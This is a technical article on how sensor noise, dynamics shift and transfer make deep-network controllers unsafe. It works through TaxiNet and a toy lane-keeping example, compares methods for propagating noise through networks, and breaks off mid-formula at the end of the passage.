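# Noise and transferability as sources of unsafe behaviour in deep neural network controllers

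## Neural-network controllers and what makes their actions unsafe

A neural-network controller is a trained network that maps sensor readings to actions on a physical or simulated system. A reading may be a camera image, a speed or an estimate of position, and an action may be a steering angle, a motor command or a movement of a robot's hand. The network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Engineers set these numbers in training, either by fitting the network to recorded behaviour or by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error that favours actions whose results score highly. Researchers also call the trained network a policy and write it as π.

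A neural-network controller can cause an accident even when every part works and nobody has attacked it. Its readings may contain random error, or its operating conditions may differ from those in training. In *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies*, Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025) expect slight differences between training and deployment in physical systems because of signal noise, production tolerances and recalibration. They warn that even minor changes in the data distribution can have a significant impact.

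### Controllers in use in 2026

Some of these networks already control robots in factories. Gemini Robotics 2.5 from Google DeepMind is a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. According to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026), a humanoid robot running this model sorted metal brackets into trays on active Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, in a pilot with a 96% success rate.

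Lambert (2026) reported in *Mercedes-Benz signs deal to put Wayve AI Driver in cars* an agreement to bring Wayve's learned driving system into production cars within two years. Nvidia's Alpamayo turns sensor input into steering, braking and acceleration, and SlashGear's *Nvidia Claims New AI Tech Brings 'Humanlike Thinking' To Self-Driving Cars* (2026) named the Mercedes-Benz CLA as the first car due to carry it.

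Racing drones use much smaller networks. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and Blaha, 2026) describes one that sends commands straight to the motors 500 times a second. The drone beat three human world champions in a 2025 knockout tournament in Abu Dhabi.

Aircraft trials go back a little further. Bowers and Thomas, in *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft*, analysed the hazards of flight-testing the XQ-58A, a large uncrewed aircraft that a neural network first flew in July 2023. In July 2026 the US defence research agency DARPA announced that an AI agent was flying a modified F-16 with a human pilot aboard to monitor it (DARPA, 2026). Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* (2026) reported in November that the Swedish manufacturer Saab had flown its own agents on the Gripen E fighter. Neither announcement identifies the agent as a neural network, so the XQ-58A is the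 clearest example of neural-network control.

### The feedback loop

All these systems share one structure, and a slow aeroplane shows it well. TaxiNet is a network that researchers have used for years as a test problem. It receives images from a camera on the right wing of a Cessna 208B taxiing at 5 metres per second, and its output serves to steer the aircraft along the centreline of a runway. Four quantities describe what happens at each moment, or time step, t:

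- the state xₜ, which for the aircraft is its sideways distance from the centreline and the angle of its nose to that line;
- the reading oₜ = h(xₜ) + εₜ, where h stands for what a perfect sensor would deliver in that state (a clean image, say) and εₜ for random error;
- the action uₜ = π(oₜ), here a steering angle;
- the next state xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ), where f stands for the dynamics, the way the system responds to an action.

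The camera then records the new state, and the cycle repeats. In this feedback loop, each action changes the state, and the sensors' reading of the new state determines the next action.

The function f takes the true state as input, while the network receives only the reading. An error in the reading therefore affects the aircraft only through the action it produces, and f applies that action to the aircraft's real position. *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems* (Zhi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the same convention in its formal model, in the simpler case where the reading is the state plus noise.

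In TaxiNet the network estimates the sideways distance p and the heading error θ, and a fixed rule turns these estimates into a steering angle, φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) treats the network and the rule together as the controller. One can equally well draw the boundary after the network, as *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) does by separating the real state from the network's estimate of it. The network's own mistakes then count as noise, as part of the error ε in the steering rule's input. In MonoRace, too, the control network receives an estimated state from a separate perception process, as the co-author Guido de Croon explained in Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots*.

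### Inputs, actions and trajectories

Most trained networks are deterministic in use, which means that the same reading always gives the same action. An action still has a probability because the readings vary. For example, suppose a function returns its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise, and the input is −2, −1, 1 or 2 with equal probability. The output is 0 half the time, 1 a quarter of the time and 2 a quarter of the time. The output of this deterministic function therefore has a probability distribution, with a different shape from that of the input.

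The general rule is the same. For any set A of actions,

P(u ∈ A) = P(π(o) ∈ A),

so the probability of an action in A is the total probability of the readings that the network maps into A. The output distribution thus belongs to the network and its inputs jointly, and a change in the inputs alone will generally change it. (Some controllers also draw their action at random, which adds a second source of spread.)

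Three distributions should be distinguished. The input distribution gives the probabilities of sensor readings and depends on both the states the system visits and the sensor error. The output distribution gives the probabilities of individual actions. The trajectory distribution, which determines safety, gives the probabilities of whole sequences of states, x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on.

The frequency of each action does not determine the trajectory. Suppose a vehicle makes eight sideways moves of 20 cm, four to the left and four to the right. If left and right alternate, it stays within 20 cm of where it began. If the four left moves come first, it reaches 80 cm. Both runs have the same action frequencies, but only the second may take the vehicle far enough to end in a ditch.

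Testing a network on single inputs differs in the same way from testing the loop. Some tools can certify that a network's output stays nearly constant under small changes to a given image. Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, point out that such a certificate does not address how the network and environment behave over many steps. They instead searched for the most likely sequence of image disturbances that would cause the taxiing aircraft to fail. The loop also makes the distributions depend on one another, since current actions determine which states, and hence which readings, come next.

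### The unsafe set

Safety needs a criterion outside the network, usually an unsafe set of states that the system must not enter. Zhi and colleagues require every run to start outside this set and then consider the probability that a trajectory stays outside. If that probability is one, the system is almost surely safe. Otherwise, the length of the run matters. The safety probability over a horizon of T steps is the probability that no state up to step T lies in the unsafe set, and it cannot increase as T grows.

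Engineers decide where to draw the boundary between safe and unsafe states, and different teams have drawn it differently for TaxiNet. One property in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* requires the aircraft to stay on the runway. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) used Boeing's main requirement, which was to track the centreline to within 1.5 m. An aircraft 2 m off the centreline but still on the runway meets the first criterion and violates the second, so a probability of unsafe behaviour means little unless the reader knows which criterion was used.

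On this view, an action is unsafe because of the states it leads to. An action u is unsafe in state x if f(x, u) lies in the unsafe set, or if it leaves the system in a state from which entering the unsafe set has become hard to avoid. How rare or extreme the action looks does not determine whether it is unsafe. A sharp turn of the wheel is unusual in the middle of a wide, empty runway, but at walking pace it may do no harm. In an unusual state, a sharp turn may even be the correct response.

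The opposite case deserves more attention, because common safeguards miss it. Bowers and Thomas used a method of hazard analysis called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which lists four ways for a command to be unsafe:

- the controller omits a command that the situation requires;
- it gives a command that creates a hazard in that situation;
- it gives the command too early, too late or out of order;
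- it stops the command too soon or holds it too long.

None of the four requires an extreme value. Breaking off a landing is a routine and normally cautious manoeuvre, but in their worked example an uncrewed aircraft does so when it has too little fuel for another attempt.

The XQ-58A had command limiters, software that clips each of the network's commands to a permitted range. In an analysis before the flight test, Bowers and Thomas found that the limiters could not stop unsafe combinations of commands that were each within range. The limiters also did not account for past commands, so a growing oscillation could still develop, with each correction overshooting the last. This shows why checking the size of each action cannot replace checking the states that follow.

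### Noise, transfer and shift

Input noise is random error in the information a controller receives about the true state. A car has a noisy input if its position reading jumps 20 cm to the left and then 10 cm to the right while the car stands still. Researchers often simulate this by adding Gaussian noise, which consists of random numbers from the bell-shaped normal distribution. *Robust Gymnasium* (2025), a collection of simulated test tasks, adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.15 to the observed state of a running robot. *SAVER* (2024) adds noise to every pixel of TaxiNet's image. The simulated aircraft began 5 m from the centreline and taxied 100 m, and with the noisy images it was less than 90% likely to get within 1 m of the line.

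When the noise is on the action instead, the network receives a correct reading and returns its usual action, but the system carries out a slightly different one. *Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore classifies action noise as a disturbance of the environment.

Transfer is the use of a trained network in conditions other than those it was trained in, as when Saab's agents controlled a real Gripen after millions of simulated flight hours. Transferability is how well a controller's behaviour carries over to the new conditions. Developers have an interest in reporting it favourably. For example, the chief executive of Apptronik, which makes the humanoid in the Mercedes-Benz pilot, reported very little loss of performance in the move to the factory, according to Infobae.

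One way conditions can change is through an input shift, in which different inputs occur but the right action for each input stays the same. If TaxiNet's training images all came from midday and the aircraft taxis in the evening, the camera images will contain long shadows that were rare or absent in training. The correct steering angle for each image has not changed, but the network may not have learned it.

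A dynamics shift is a change in how the system responds to an action, so f changes while the policy π stays the same. *Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning* tests this by scaling the mass of a simulated robot's body after training and running the old policy on the heavier or lighter robot. The same motor command then produces a different movement, even if every sensor reading is exact.

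In practice, transfer usually changes both the dynamics and the input. According to UA.News' *MonoRace drone outruns former world champions in Abu Dhabi*, MonoRace's training varied the drone's weight, voltage, aerodynamic drag and propeller condition, which all affect the dynamics. It also varied the sensor noise, which affects the input.

A controller can behave unsafely without an adversary. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) sorts robustness problems by what is uncertain (the observation, the dynamics, the action or the reward) and, separately, by how the theory treats an adversary. Random sensor error and a deliberately falsified reading both concern the observation, but an attacker chooses the falsified reading for its effect. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng et al., 2026) surveys deliberate attacks and the defences against them, drawing on more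 than 500 papers.

Research on adversarial attacks also uses the word "transferability", to mean that an input crafted to fool one network often fools another. This is largely unrelated to the transferability of a controller, which concerns how a single network behaves when the conditions around it change.

### A lane-keeping controller

The simplest useful example of the loop is a car that has to stay in its lane. The car's state is a single number y, its offset in metres from the lane centre, positive to the right.

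| Part of the loop | Lane-keeping controller |
|---|---|
| State | y, the offset from the lane centre |
| Reading | o = y + ε, with ε Gaussian, mean 0, standard deviation 0.5 m, independent at each step |
| Action | u = −0.1·o, a sideways movement in metres |
| Next state | y + u |
| Unsafe set | all y with \|y\| > 0.6 m |
| Rate | 10 steps per second |

The 0.6 m limit would suit a 1.8 m wide car in a 3 m wide lane, where a larger offset puts a wheel over the line.

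The controller is a network of two neurons of the commonest type, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The first neuron computes max(0, o) and responds only to readings on the right of the centre. The second computes max(0, −o) and responds only to those on the left. The output layer weights and adds them:

u = −0.1·max(0, o) + 0.1·max(0, −o) = −0.1·o.

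A reading of 0.5 m to the right thus gives u = −0.05, a movement of 5 cm to the left. The network is fixed and deterministic, and ε is the only random element in the loop.

The model is greatly simplified. Steering moves this car sideways at once, whereas steering the taxiing aircraft changes its heading, which then changes its position. The model also treats errors as independent, although low sun on a real camera may push many successive readings the same way. The error of 0.5 m is large relative to the limit of 0.6 m. The figures don't describe any particular car and were chosen to keep the arithmetic short.

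## How input noise changes the output of a network

The lane-keeping controller multiplies every reading by −0.1, so a reading error with a standard deviation of 0.5 m becomes a movement error with a standard deviation of 0.05 m. But most networks respond more steeply to some inputs than to others, and some switch abruptly from one action to another. In these networks, noise can shift the average action as well as spread the actions out. Both effects can occur in a single pass through the network, before the action affects the next reading.

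### Small noise

When the errors are small, a straight line is a good approximation to the network. Let μ be the reading without noise. Then

π(μ + ε) ≈ π(μ) + Jε,

where J, the Jacobian, is the matrix of output sensitivities. Each entry gives the rate at which one output changes with one input. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the errors, which lists the variance of each input error and the covariance of each pair. The output covariance is then approximately JΣJᵀ. For the lane-keeping controller this gives (−0.1) × 0.25 × (−0.1) = 0.0025, the square of 0.05 m. The result is exact here because the controller's response really is a straight line.

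With several inputs, the noise in the output depends on the covariances of the input errors as well as their variances, so measuring each error separately is not enough to predict it. TaxiNet's steering rule multiplies the sideways distance by −0.74 and the heading error by −0.44. Suppose the error in each estimate has a standard deviation of 1 in its own units. If the two errors are independent, the steering angle has a standard deviation of 0.86. If they are always equal, it is 1.18, and if they are always equal and opposite, it is 0.30.

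This method, called linear propagation, fails when the slope of the network changes noticeably over the range of the noise. *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks* (Kuang and Lin, 2026) illustrates this with the function sin(x) and a Gaussian input of mean zero and variance σ². The slope at zero is 1, so linear propagation predicts an output variance of σ². The true variance is (1 − e^(−2σ²))/2. For σ = 0.1, the prediction is within about 1% of the true value. For σ = 3, linear propagation predicts 9, but the true value is 0.5 because sin(x) stays between −1 and 1.

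### A shift in the average

Input errors that average zero can still shift the average output. For example, a ReLU returns 0 for an input of 0, where its graph has a kink. If the input has Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, the negative half of the errors still gives 0, but the positive half passes through unchanged and averages about 0.4. The mean output is therefore 0.5/√(2π), or about 0.2.

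For an input with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the general formula is

E[max(0, x)] = (σ/√(2π))·e^(−μ²/2σ²) + μ·Φ(μ/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The shift fades quickly away from the kink. With the same noise, a mean input of 0.5 gives a mean output of 0.54, and a mean input of 1 gives 1.004.

At the lane centre, each of the controller's two neurons has this mean output of 0.2. Their weights are −0.1 and 0.1, so the shifts cancel. Training seldom produces such exact symmetry. If the second weight were 0.08, an exact reading of zero would still produce no movement, but noisy readings would move the car 4 mm to the left on average. A test at the lane centre with clean readings would not reveal this bias. How far the bias displaces the car over many steps depends on the feedback loop.

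In a smooth network, noise shifts the mean output by roughly half the curvature times the noise variance. Linear propagation misses this shift because a straight line has no curvature. Petersen, Mishra and colleagues nevertheless showed in *Uncertainty Quantification via Stable Distribution Propagation* (2024) that linearisation is an optimal approximation for the ReLU in total variation distance. Total variation distance compares the probabilities that two distributions give to the same events and ignores how far apart the outputs are, so an approximation can do well on this measure and still have the wrong mean.

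### Noise at a decision boundary

Some networks choose between distinct actions. Suppose a car approaching an obstacle moves 1 m to the right if an internal score is positive and 1 m to the left otherwise. Without noise, the score is 0.1 and the car always goes right. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5 added to the score, the car goes right with probability Φ(0.2), or about 58% of the time, and left about 42% of the time.

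The average of these movements is 16 cm to the right. The network never produces this movement, which would take the car into the obstacle, so a mean and a variance describe the output poorly. Linear propagation is even less accurate because the slope is zero on both sides of the boundary, and it therefore predicts no spread.

Kuang and Lin use the same idea for classifiers. The probability that a wrong class outscores the right one is the mean of a step function applied to the difference between the two scores. In a controller, both options may be good ways round the obstacle, and problems arise when successive readings fall on different sides of the boundary between them.

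### Why exact computation is intractable

The lane-keeping controller's exact output distribution can be calculated in one line of arithmetic. But Kuang and Lin note that calculating it for networks in general is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large family of search problems for which nobody has a fast general method.

A logic puzzle shows why. Each input represents a statement, which is true if the input is positive and false if it is negative. Each condition in the puzzle specifies true or false for some of these statements and is met if at least one of them matches. ReLUs can compute the larger of two numbers, since max(a, b) = a + max(0, b − a), and the smaller in a similar way. For each condition, the network reverses the sign of any input that should be false, then takes the largest of the inputs concerned. The output is the smallest of these results, which is positive exactly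 when the signs of the inputs solve the puzzle.

With independent Gaussian inputs of mean zero, every pattern of signs is equally likely, so the probability of a positive output is the fraction of patterns that solve the puzzle. Anyone who could compute the exact output distribution of every network could therefore also count the solutions to every such puzzle. With fifty inputs, there are more than 10¹⁵ patterns.

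This kind of hardness describes the worst case, and a particular controller may be much easier to analyse. A general tool, however, must either approximate the answer or limit which networks it accepts.

### Moment matching, layer by layer

Moment matching approximates. It carries a mean and a covariance through the network and treats the input to every layer as Gaussian. Kuang and Lin consider layers of the form a(Ax + b) + Cx + d. Here a is the activation function, such as a ReLU, and Cx + d is a residual connection, which carries the layer's input past the activation. The procedure for each layer is as follows:

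1. Take the mean μ and covariance Σ of the layer's input.
2. Apply the weights. The quantity Ax + b has mean Aμ + b and covariance AΣAᵀ.
3. Compute the mean of each neuron after the activation, using the formula above in the case of a ReLU, and the covariance of each pair of neurons.
4. Add the residual connection, including its covariance with the activated neurons.
5. Replace the result with a Gaussian of the same mean and covariance, and pass it to the next layer.

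For a Gaussian input, only the last step introduces an error. Kuang and Lin derived exact formulas for the third and fourth steps that cover ReLUs, step functions, sines and two smooth activations. Earlier methods approximated or ignored the covariances between neurons.

In the lane-keeping controller at the lane centre, each neuron has mean 0.2 and variance 0.085 after its ReLU. The two neurons are never positive together, so their product is always zero and their covariance is −0.2 × 0.2 = −0.04. The correct output variance is 0.01 × (0.085 + 0.085 + 2 × 0.04) = 0.0025. Mean-field propagation sets all covariances between neurons to zero and gives 0.0017, so its standard deviation for the movement is 4.1 cm instead of 5 cm.

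Mean-field propagation treats neurons as independent, which can make it underestimate the output variance by an arbitrarily large factor. In a counterexample from Kuang and Lin, m neurons each copy the same input, which has variance 1, and the network outputs their average. The output equals the input, so its variance is also 1, but mean-field propagation predicts 1/m.

Unscented propagation runs the network on a few chosen inputs and estimates the output's mean and covariance from the results. Kuang and Lin show that it fails on a sine wave that equals zero at every chosen input. The method predicts a constant output of zero, although the true output varies between −1 and 1.

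In the last counterexample, moment matching itself fails. A hidden neuron returns 0 or 2 with equal probability, so its mean and variance are both 1. The next neuron fires only if its input exceeds 3, which never happens. Moment matching replaces the two values with a Gaussian of the same mean and variance, which exceeds 3 about 2.3% of the time. If the second neuron triggers an action, the predicted error grows with the size of that action. Moment matching can also underestimate how often the neuron fires. With a threshold of 1.9, the neuron fires half the time, but the Gaussian gives 18%. These errors are therefore most worrying in networks with sharp internal switches.

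Kuang and Lin proved that for smooth activations, which do not include ReLUs, the error of moment matching shrinks with the square of the input variance, while the error of linear propagation generally shrinks only in proportion to the variance. Halving the input's standard deviation therefore cuts the first error by a factor of 16 and the second by a factor of 4.

They also compared the methods on 36 kinds of network, each with three inputs and one output. When the input noise was large, the median error of linear propagation was about 340 times that of moment matching. These figures measure only errors in the mean and covariance, not how close the true output was to a Gaussian. On one set of wide networks, moment matching took 88 milliseconds, while running 65,536 samples took 1.8 seconds. The computation moment matching needs grows with the cube of the number of neurons in a layer. It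 also has no formula yet for attention, which current vision-language-action models rely on.

### Bounds on the output distribution

A safety case may need a guarantee, such as an upper limit on the probability that the car moves more than 15 cm in one step. *Exact Upper and Lower Bounds for the Output Distribution of Neural Networks* (Kofnov, Kapla and colleagues, 2025) computes upper and lower bounds on the probability that the output is at most y, for every value of y (the cumulative distribution).

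Their method uses the fact that a ReLU network divides its input space into flat-sided regions, called polytopes, and is linear on each. The lane-keeping controller has two such regions, one for positive readings and one for negative. In each region, the method finds the part where the output is at most y and integrates the input's probability density over it. The sum of these integrals is the output's cumulative distribution at y. The result is exact if the input density is piecewise polynomial. For other densities, the method integrates one simple function that lies above the density and another that lies below it, which gives upper and lower bounds on the cumulative distribution. If the network uses other activations, the method first encloses it between two ReLU networks. In the published version, Kofnov and colleagues require these activations to be continuous, monotonic and piecewise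 twice differentiable.

The bounds hold with certainty and converge to the true distribution as the pieces become finer, but they require the noise to have a known density on a bounded box. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so an engineer must cut it off. Cutting off the lane-keeping noise at 2.5 m either way omits a probability of about 6 in 10 million, which the engineer can add to the upper bound.

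The larger obstacle is the number of regions, which can grow exponentially with the number of inputs times the number of layers. Kofnov and colleagues tested small networks with one to three noisy inputs, but a camera image has many thousands. The average gap between their bounds ranged from less than 0.0001 to 0.076, depending on the data. Even a gap of 0.01 is too wide for rare actions; for example, the lane-keeping car at the lane centre moves more than 15 cm with a probability of only 0.0027.

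### Mixtures of Gaussians

A weighted mixture of Gaussians can have more than one peak, so it can represent the car that goes either left or right. In *Input uncertainty propagation through trained neural networks*, Monchot, Coquelin and colleagues (2023) model sensor noise by passing such mixtures through trained networks. They split a Gaussian into smaller ones where one would be too inaccurate, and prove that the estimated output distribution converges to the true one.

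To decide when to split, they use the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the smallest average distance probability must move to turn one distribution into another. *Finite Neural Networks as Mixtures of Gaussian Processes* (Adams, Patanè and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the same distance to bound the total error. At each layer, the method replaces the distribution with a finite set of points, giving each point the probability of the region nearest to it. The activation is then applied to the points exactly. The next layer's weights are random in this setting, so they spread each point into a Gaussian, and the result is a new mixture. The method merges some of the Gaussians to keep their number manageable, and adds up error bounds for every step.

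With enough points, the bound can be as small as the user likes, but deeper networks require more computation. For a standard Gaussian, 100 evenly spaced points guarantee an error below 0.05 standard deviations.

A controller normally has fixed weights, so it maps each point to a single point. *Efficient Uncertainty Propagation with Guarantees in Wasserstein Distance* (Figueiredo, Adams et al., 2025) covers this case for any function that is piecewise Lipschitz, meaning that its steepness is limited on each piece. Because engineers estimate sensor noise from data, the input distribution is itself uncertain, and the method allows for this by including every distribution within a chosen Wasserstein distance of the assumed one. If the real noise in the lane-keeping example is within 10 cm of the assumed Gaussian, the distribution of movements is within 1 cm of the predicted one.

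However, a small Wasserstein distance does not rule out a rare, large action. Moving one thousandth of the probability by one metre changes the average distance by only 1 mm. Bounds on the cumulative distribution limit the probability of a dangerous action more directly.

### Estimating the output of wide random networks

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) use statistics beyond means and covariances in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. They study multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), plain layered networks without attention. Their estimator computes a particular network's average output over Gaussian inputs from its weights, without running the network on any of those inputs.

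The estimator works by tracking cumulants, which are quantities that describe a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means and the second-order ones are the covariances. Higher-order cumulants are zero for a Gaussian, so they measure how far the distribution departs from one. At every layer, the estimator updates the cumulants up to a chosen order K. In a network with n neurons per layer, the mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/nᴷ when n is large.

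Wu and colleagues proved that their best version needs about n times fewer operations than random sampling to reach the same accuracy. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, polynomial activations and a sufficiently small target error. They also tested ReLU networks with 256 neurons per layer. With two hidden layers, the estimator was about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling, and with four it was 10 to 100 times as efficient. With eight layers, it did worse than sampling once K reached 4. Its advantage was greatest for rare outputs, which matters for estimating the risk of an accident.

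These savings are in arithmetic operations, and the current code often takes longer to run than sampling. The main difficulty for control is that the weights must be random, as they are before training. The guarantee is also an average over such networks, so it does not certify any single one. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, particular higher-order departures from a Gaussian can become much more important in a trained network, and the estimator would have to be adapted to track them. Every useful controller is a trained network, so the result is a step towards a tool for controllers but cannot yet certify one.

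### The Lipschitz bound

A much simpler guarantee needs no knowledge of the noise distribution. The Lipschitz constant L of a function is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs:

‖π(o) − π(o′)‖ ≤ L·‖o − o′‖.

The lane-keeping controller has a Lipschitz constant L of 0.1, so a reading error of 1.5 m changes the movement by at most 15 cm. This bound holds for every error of that size, including one chosen by an attacker. Gaussian errors have no maximum size, so L does not set a maximum for their effect. A network that jumps between two actions has no finite L.

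Finding L exactly is hard for a large network, so a common shortcut is to take the largest factor by which each layer can stretch distances and multiply these factors. In the lane-keeping controller, the first layer turns a reading o into the pair (o, −o), which stretches distances by √2. The ReLUs don't increase distances. The output layer, with weights −0.1 and 0.1, can stretch them by up to 0.1√2. The product is 0.2, twice the true value of L.

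The bound is too large because the output layer amplifies changes most when one neuron rises and the other falls by the same amount, but only one of the two is active at a time in this network. The product combines the worst case of each layer, even when no input can produce them all at once. If each of ten layers contributed a further factor of two, the bound would be about a thousand times too large.

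Even the exact Lipschitz constant, L, overstates the effect of ordinary noise. It measures how fast the output changes in the steepest direction at the steepest point, which may be far from any input the controller receives. Random errors also point mostly in other directions. Suppose a network takes 10,000 pixels as input and outputs one steering angle, and independent noise of standard deviation σ is added to each pixel. The total error has a length of about 100σ, so the Lipschitz bound on the change in angle is about 100Lσ. If the network is close to linear over the range of the noise, the standard deviation of the angle is at most Lσ, so the bound is at least 100 times the typical change.

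### Random noise and the worst case

The same geometry explains why random noise rarely finds the input that does the most harm. An attacker moves an image straight towards a nearby decision boundary. A random perturbation of length r, spread over d inputs, moves it only about r/√d in that direction. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, d is 3,072, so this distance is about r/55. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) proved that, near a locally flat boundary, the probability that random noise causes a misclassification is exponentially small in d.

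They also measured the effect on each image whose classification an attack could change. They took the smallest successful attack they had found and tried 2,000 random perturbations of up to a given multiple of that attack's size. The figures below are for networks that each distinguish two classes, tested on images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs.

| Perturbation | Images misclassified |
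|---|---|
| Small deliberate attack | 90% of all images |
| Random, up to 2 times as large | 0.17% of the images open to attack |
| Random, up to 5 times as large | 2.6% of the images open to attack |
| Random, up to 10 times as large | 41% of the images open to attack |

A perfectly flat boundary would make the last two figures close to zero, so either the real boundaries curve or the attacks were not the smallest possible. Random noise is still far less effective than an attack. On ImageNet, whose images have about 150,000 input values, attacks succeeded on 94% of images for one standard network. Random perturbations up to ten times as large as the attacks changed the output for only 2.5% of those images.

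Most of these images were open to attack, yet hardly any changed class under random noise of twice the size. Tolerance of random noise is therefore weak evidence that a network tolerates the worst case, and vulnerability to attack is equally weak evidence that random noise will change its output. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, training with random noise barely reduced susceptibility to attack, and accuracy fell considerably.

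The gap between the effects of random and adversarial noise depends on the network having many inputs and on typical inputs lying some distance from the decision boundary. Sutton and colleagues constructed a case in which that distance shrinks towards zero as the number of inputs, d, grows, and random noise then causes output errors with a probability that does not tend to zero. The lane-keeping controller has only one input, so random noise soon produces every input error, up to a given size, that an attacker could choose.

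The results also concern noise with the same variance in every direction. Low sun or a dirty lens, however, changes many pixels together, which gives Σ a large variance in a few directions. If the network is sensitive to one of those directions, JΣJᵀ is large even though each pixel changes only slightly. A camera-based controller can therefore pass a test with independent pixel noise and still steer badly in low sun.

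## How noise accumulates when the network controls a system

The lane-keeping car takes each reading from the position that its earlier movements produced, so the effects of successive errors add up. Putting the action u = −0.1(y + ε) into the rule for the next state gives

y′ = y + u = 0.9y − 0.1ε.

Each step reduces the current offset by a tenth and subtracts a tenth of the latest error. The effect of any one error therefore fades by 10% a step, and about 12% of it remains after two seconds.

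### The spread of the car's position

The latest error is independent of the current offset, so the two variances add. If V is the variance of the offset, then

V′ = 0.81V + 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.81V + 0.0025.

For a car that starts at the lane centre, the standard deviation of the offset is 5 cm after one step and 10.8 cm after ten. The variance V levels off at 0.0025/0.19 m², where the correction removes as much variance as the noise adds. The standard deviation is then about 11.5 cm. Without the correction, the errors would accumulate as a random walk, and the standard deviation would reach 60 cm after 144 steps.

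The offset is a sum of Gaussian errors, so it is also Gaussian. The lane limit of 0.6 m is 5.23 standard deviations from the centre, and the chance of being outside it at a given step is about 1.7 in 10 million. At ten steps per second, this averages one step outside the lane per week of driving.

If the sensor noise doubles, the standard deviation of the offset also doubles, to 0.229 m. But the chance of being outside the lane rises to about 0.9%, roughly 50,000 times as high, and the car spends about half a minute of every hour there. The reason lies in the formula for a Gaussian tail. For a limit L several standard deviations s away,

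P(|y| > L) ≈ √(2/π)·(s/L)·e^(−L²/2s²).

Doubling s divides the exponent by four, from 13.7 to 3.4, which alone raises the probability almost 29,000 times. The factor s/L roughly doubles it again. Even 10% more noise makes the car about 12 times as likely to be outside the lane. A controller tested with slightly less noise than it meets in service can therefore look far safer than it is. The calculation also depends on the errors being Gaussian, and the risk would be higher with a sensor that produces large errors more often than a Gaussian distribution predicts.

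When one output weight is 0.08 instead of 0.1, noise causes a leftward bias of 4 mm per step. The loop also limits the resulting drift. As the car moves left, the normal correction to the right grows until it balances the bias about 4.5 cm from the centre.

Uncertainty about the noise itself behaves similarly. *Formal Uncertainty Propagation for Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Additive Noise* (Adams, Figueiredo and Laurenti, 2025) bounds how far the true distribution of states can be from a predicted one. It proves that the bound settles at a fixed value if the system is contracting, meaning that each step brings any two states closer together. In the lane-keeping example, an error of 10 cm in the assumed noise distribution, measured by Wasserstein distance, adds at most 1 cm of uncertainty per step. The loop keeps 90% of the previous uncertainty, so the total never exceeds 10 cm. This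 guarantee is valid but weak, because the offset's standard deviation is only 11.5 cm.

### Gain, delay and correlated errors

The gain k is the size of the correction relative to the measured offset, 0.1 in the example. For a general gain, y′ = (1 − k)y − kε, and the variance of y settles at kσ²/(2 − k), where σ is the standard deviation of the reading error. A higher gain corrects real offsets faster but also passes on more noise. With a gain of 1, the car would jump to wherever the latest reading put the lane centre, and its position would be as noisy as the sensor. With a gain above 2, each correction overshoots the centre by more than the original offset, so the car swings further out each time, even without noise.

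A very low gain also works poorly, because the controller must correct for other disturbances. A steady crosswind that pushes the car 2 cm per step would hold it 20 cm off centre with a gain of 0.1 and 40 cm off with a gain of 0.05.

Delay makes the controller correct an offset that the car no longer has. If each action uses a reading from five steps earlier, the standard deviation of the offset rises from 11.5 to 15 cm. With a delay of 16 steps, the loop is unstable even with perfect readings.

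Correlated errors are more harmful than independent ones. Errors to the left and right partly cancel, but they cancel less when each error resembles the one before it. If successive errors have a correlation of 0.9, the car is outside the lane 9% of the time, even though each reading is as accurate as when the errors are independent.

| Change to the lane-keeping example | Standard deviation of offset | Chance of being outside the lane |
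|---|---|---|
| None | 0.115 m | 0.000017% |
| Readings half a second late | 0.150 m | 0.006% |
| Gain of 0.2 | 0.167 m | 0.03% |
| Noise doubled to 1 m | 0.229 m | 0.9% |
| Correlation of 0.9 between successive errors | 0.354 m | 9% |

A noise specification that gives only the standard deviation therefore leaves out the property that matters most here.

A neural network's gain varies with its input, and the Lipschitz constant is the upper limit of that gain. *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* (2024) compares controllers with different Lipschitz limits at holding a pendulum upright. Under ordinary conditions, an unconstrained network and one with a limit of 4 performed similarly. Under adversarial attack, the unconstrained network could not keep the pendulum up, while the constrained one showed only minor oscillations. Tolerance of delays and attacks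 fell smoothly as the limit rose.

### Controllers that amplify small differences

Two lane-keeping cars that start at slightly different offsets and receive the same errors converge, because the gap between them shrinks by 10% per step. The maximal Lyapunov exponent expresses this as a rate. If δ₀ is a very small initial gap between two states and δₜ is the gap after t steps, the exponent is the long-run value of

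λ = (1/t)·ln(|δₜ|/|δ₀|).

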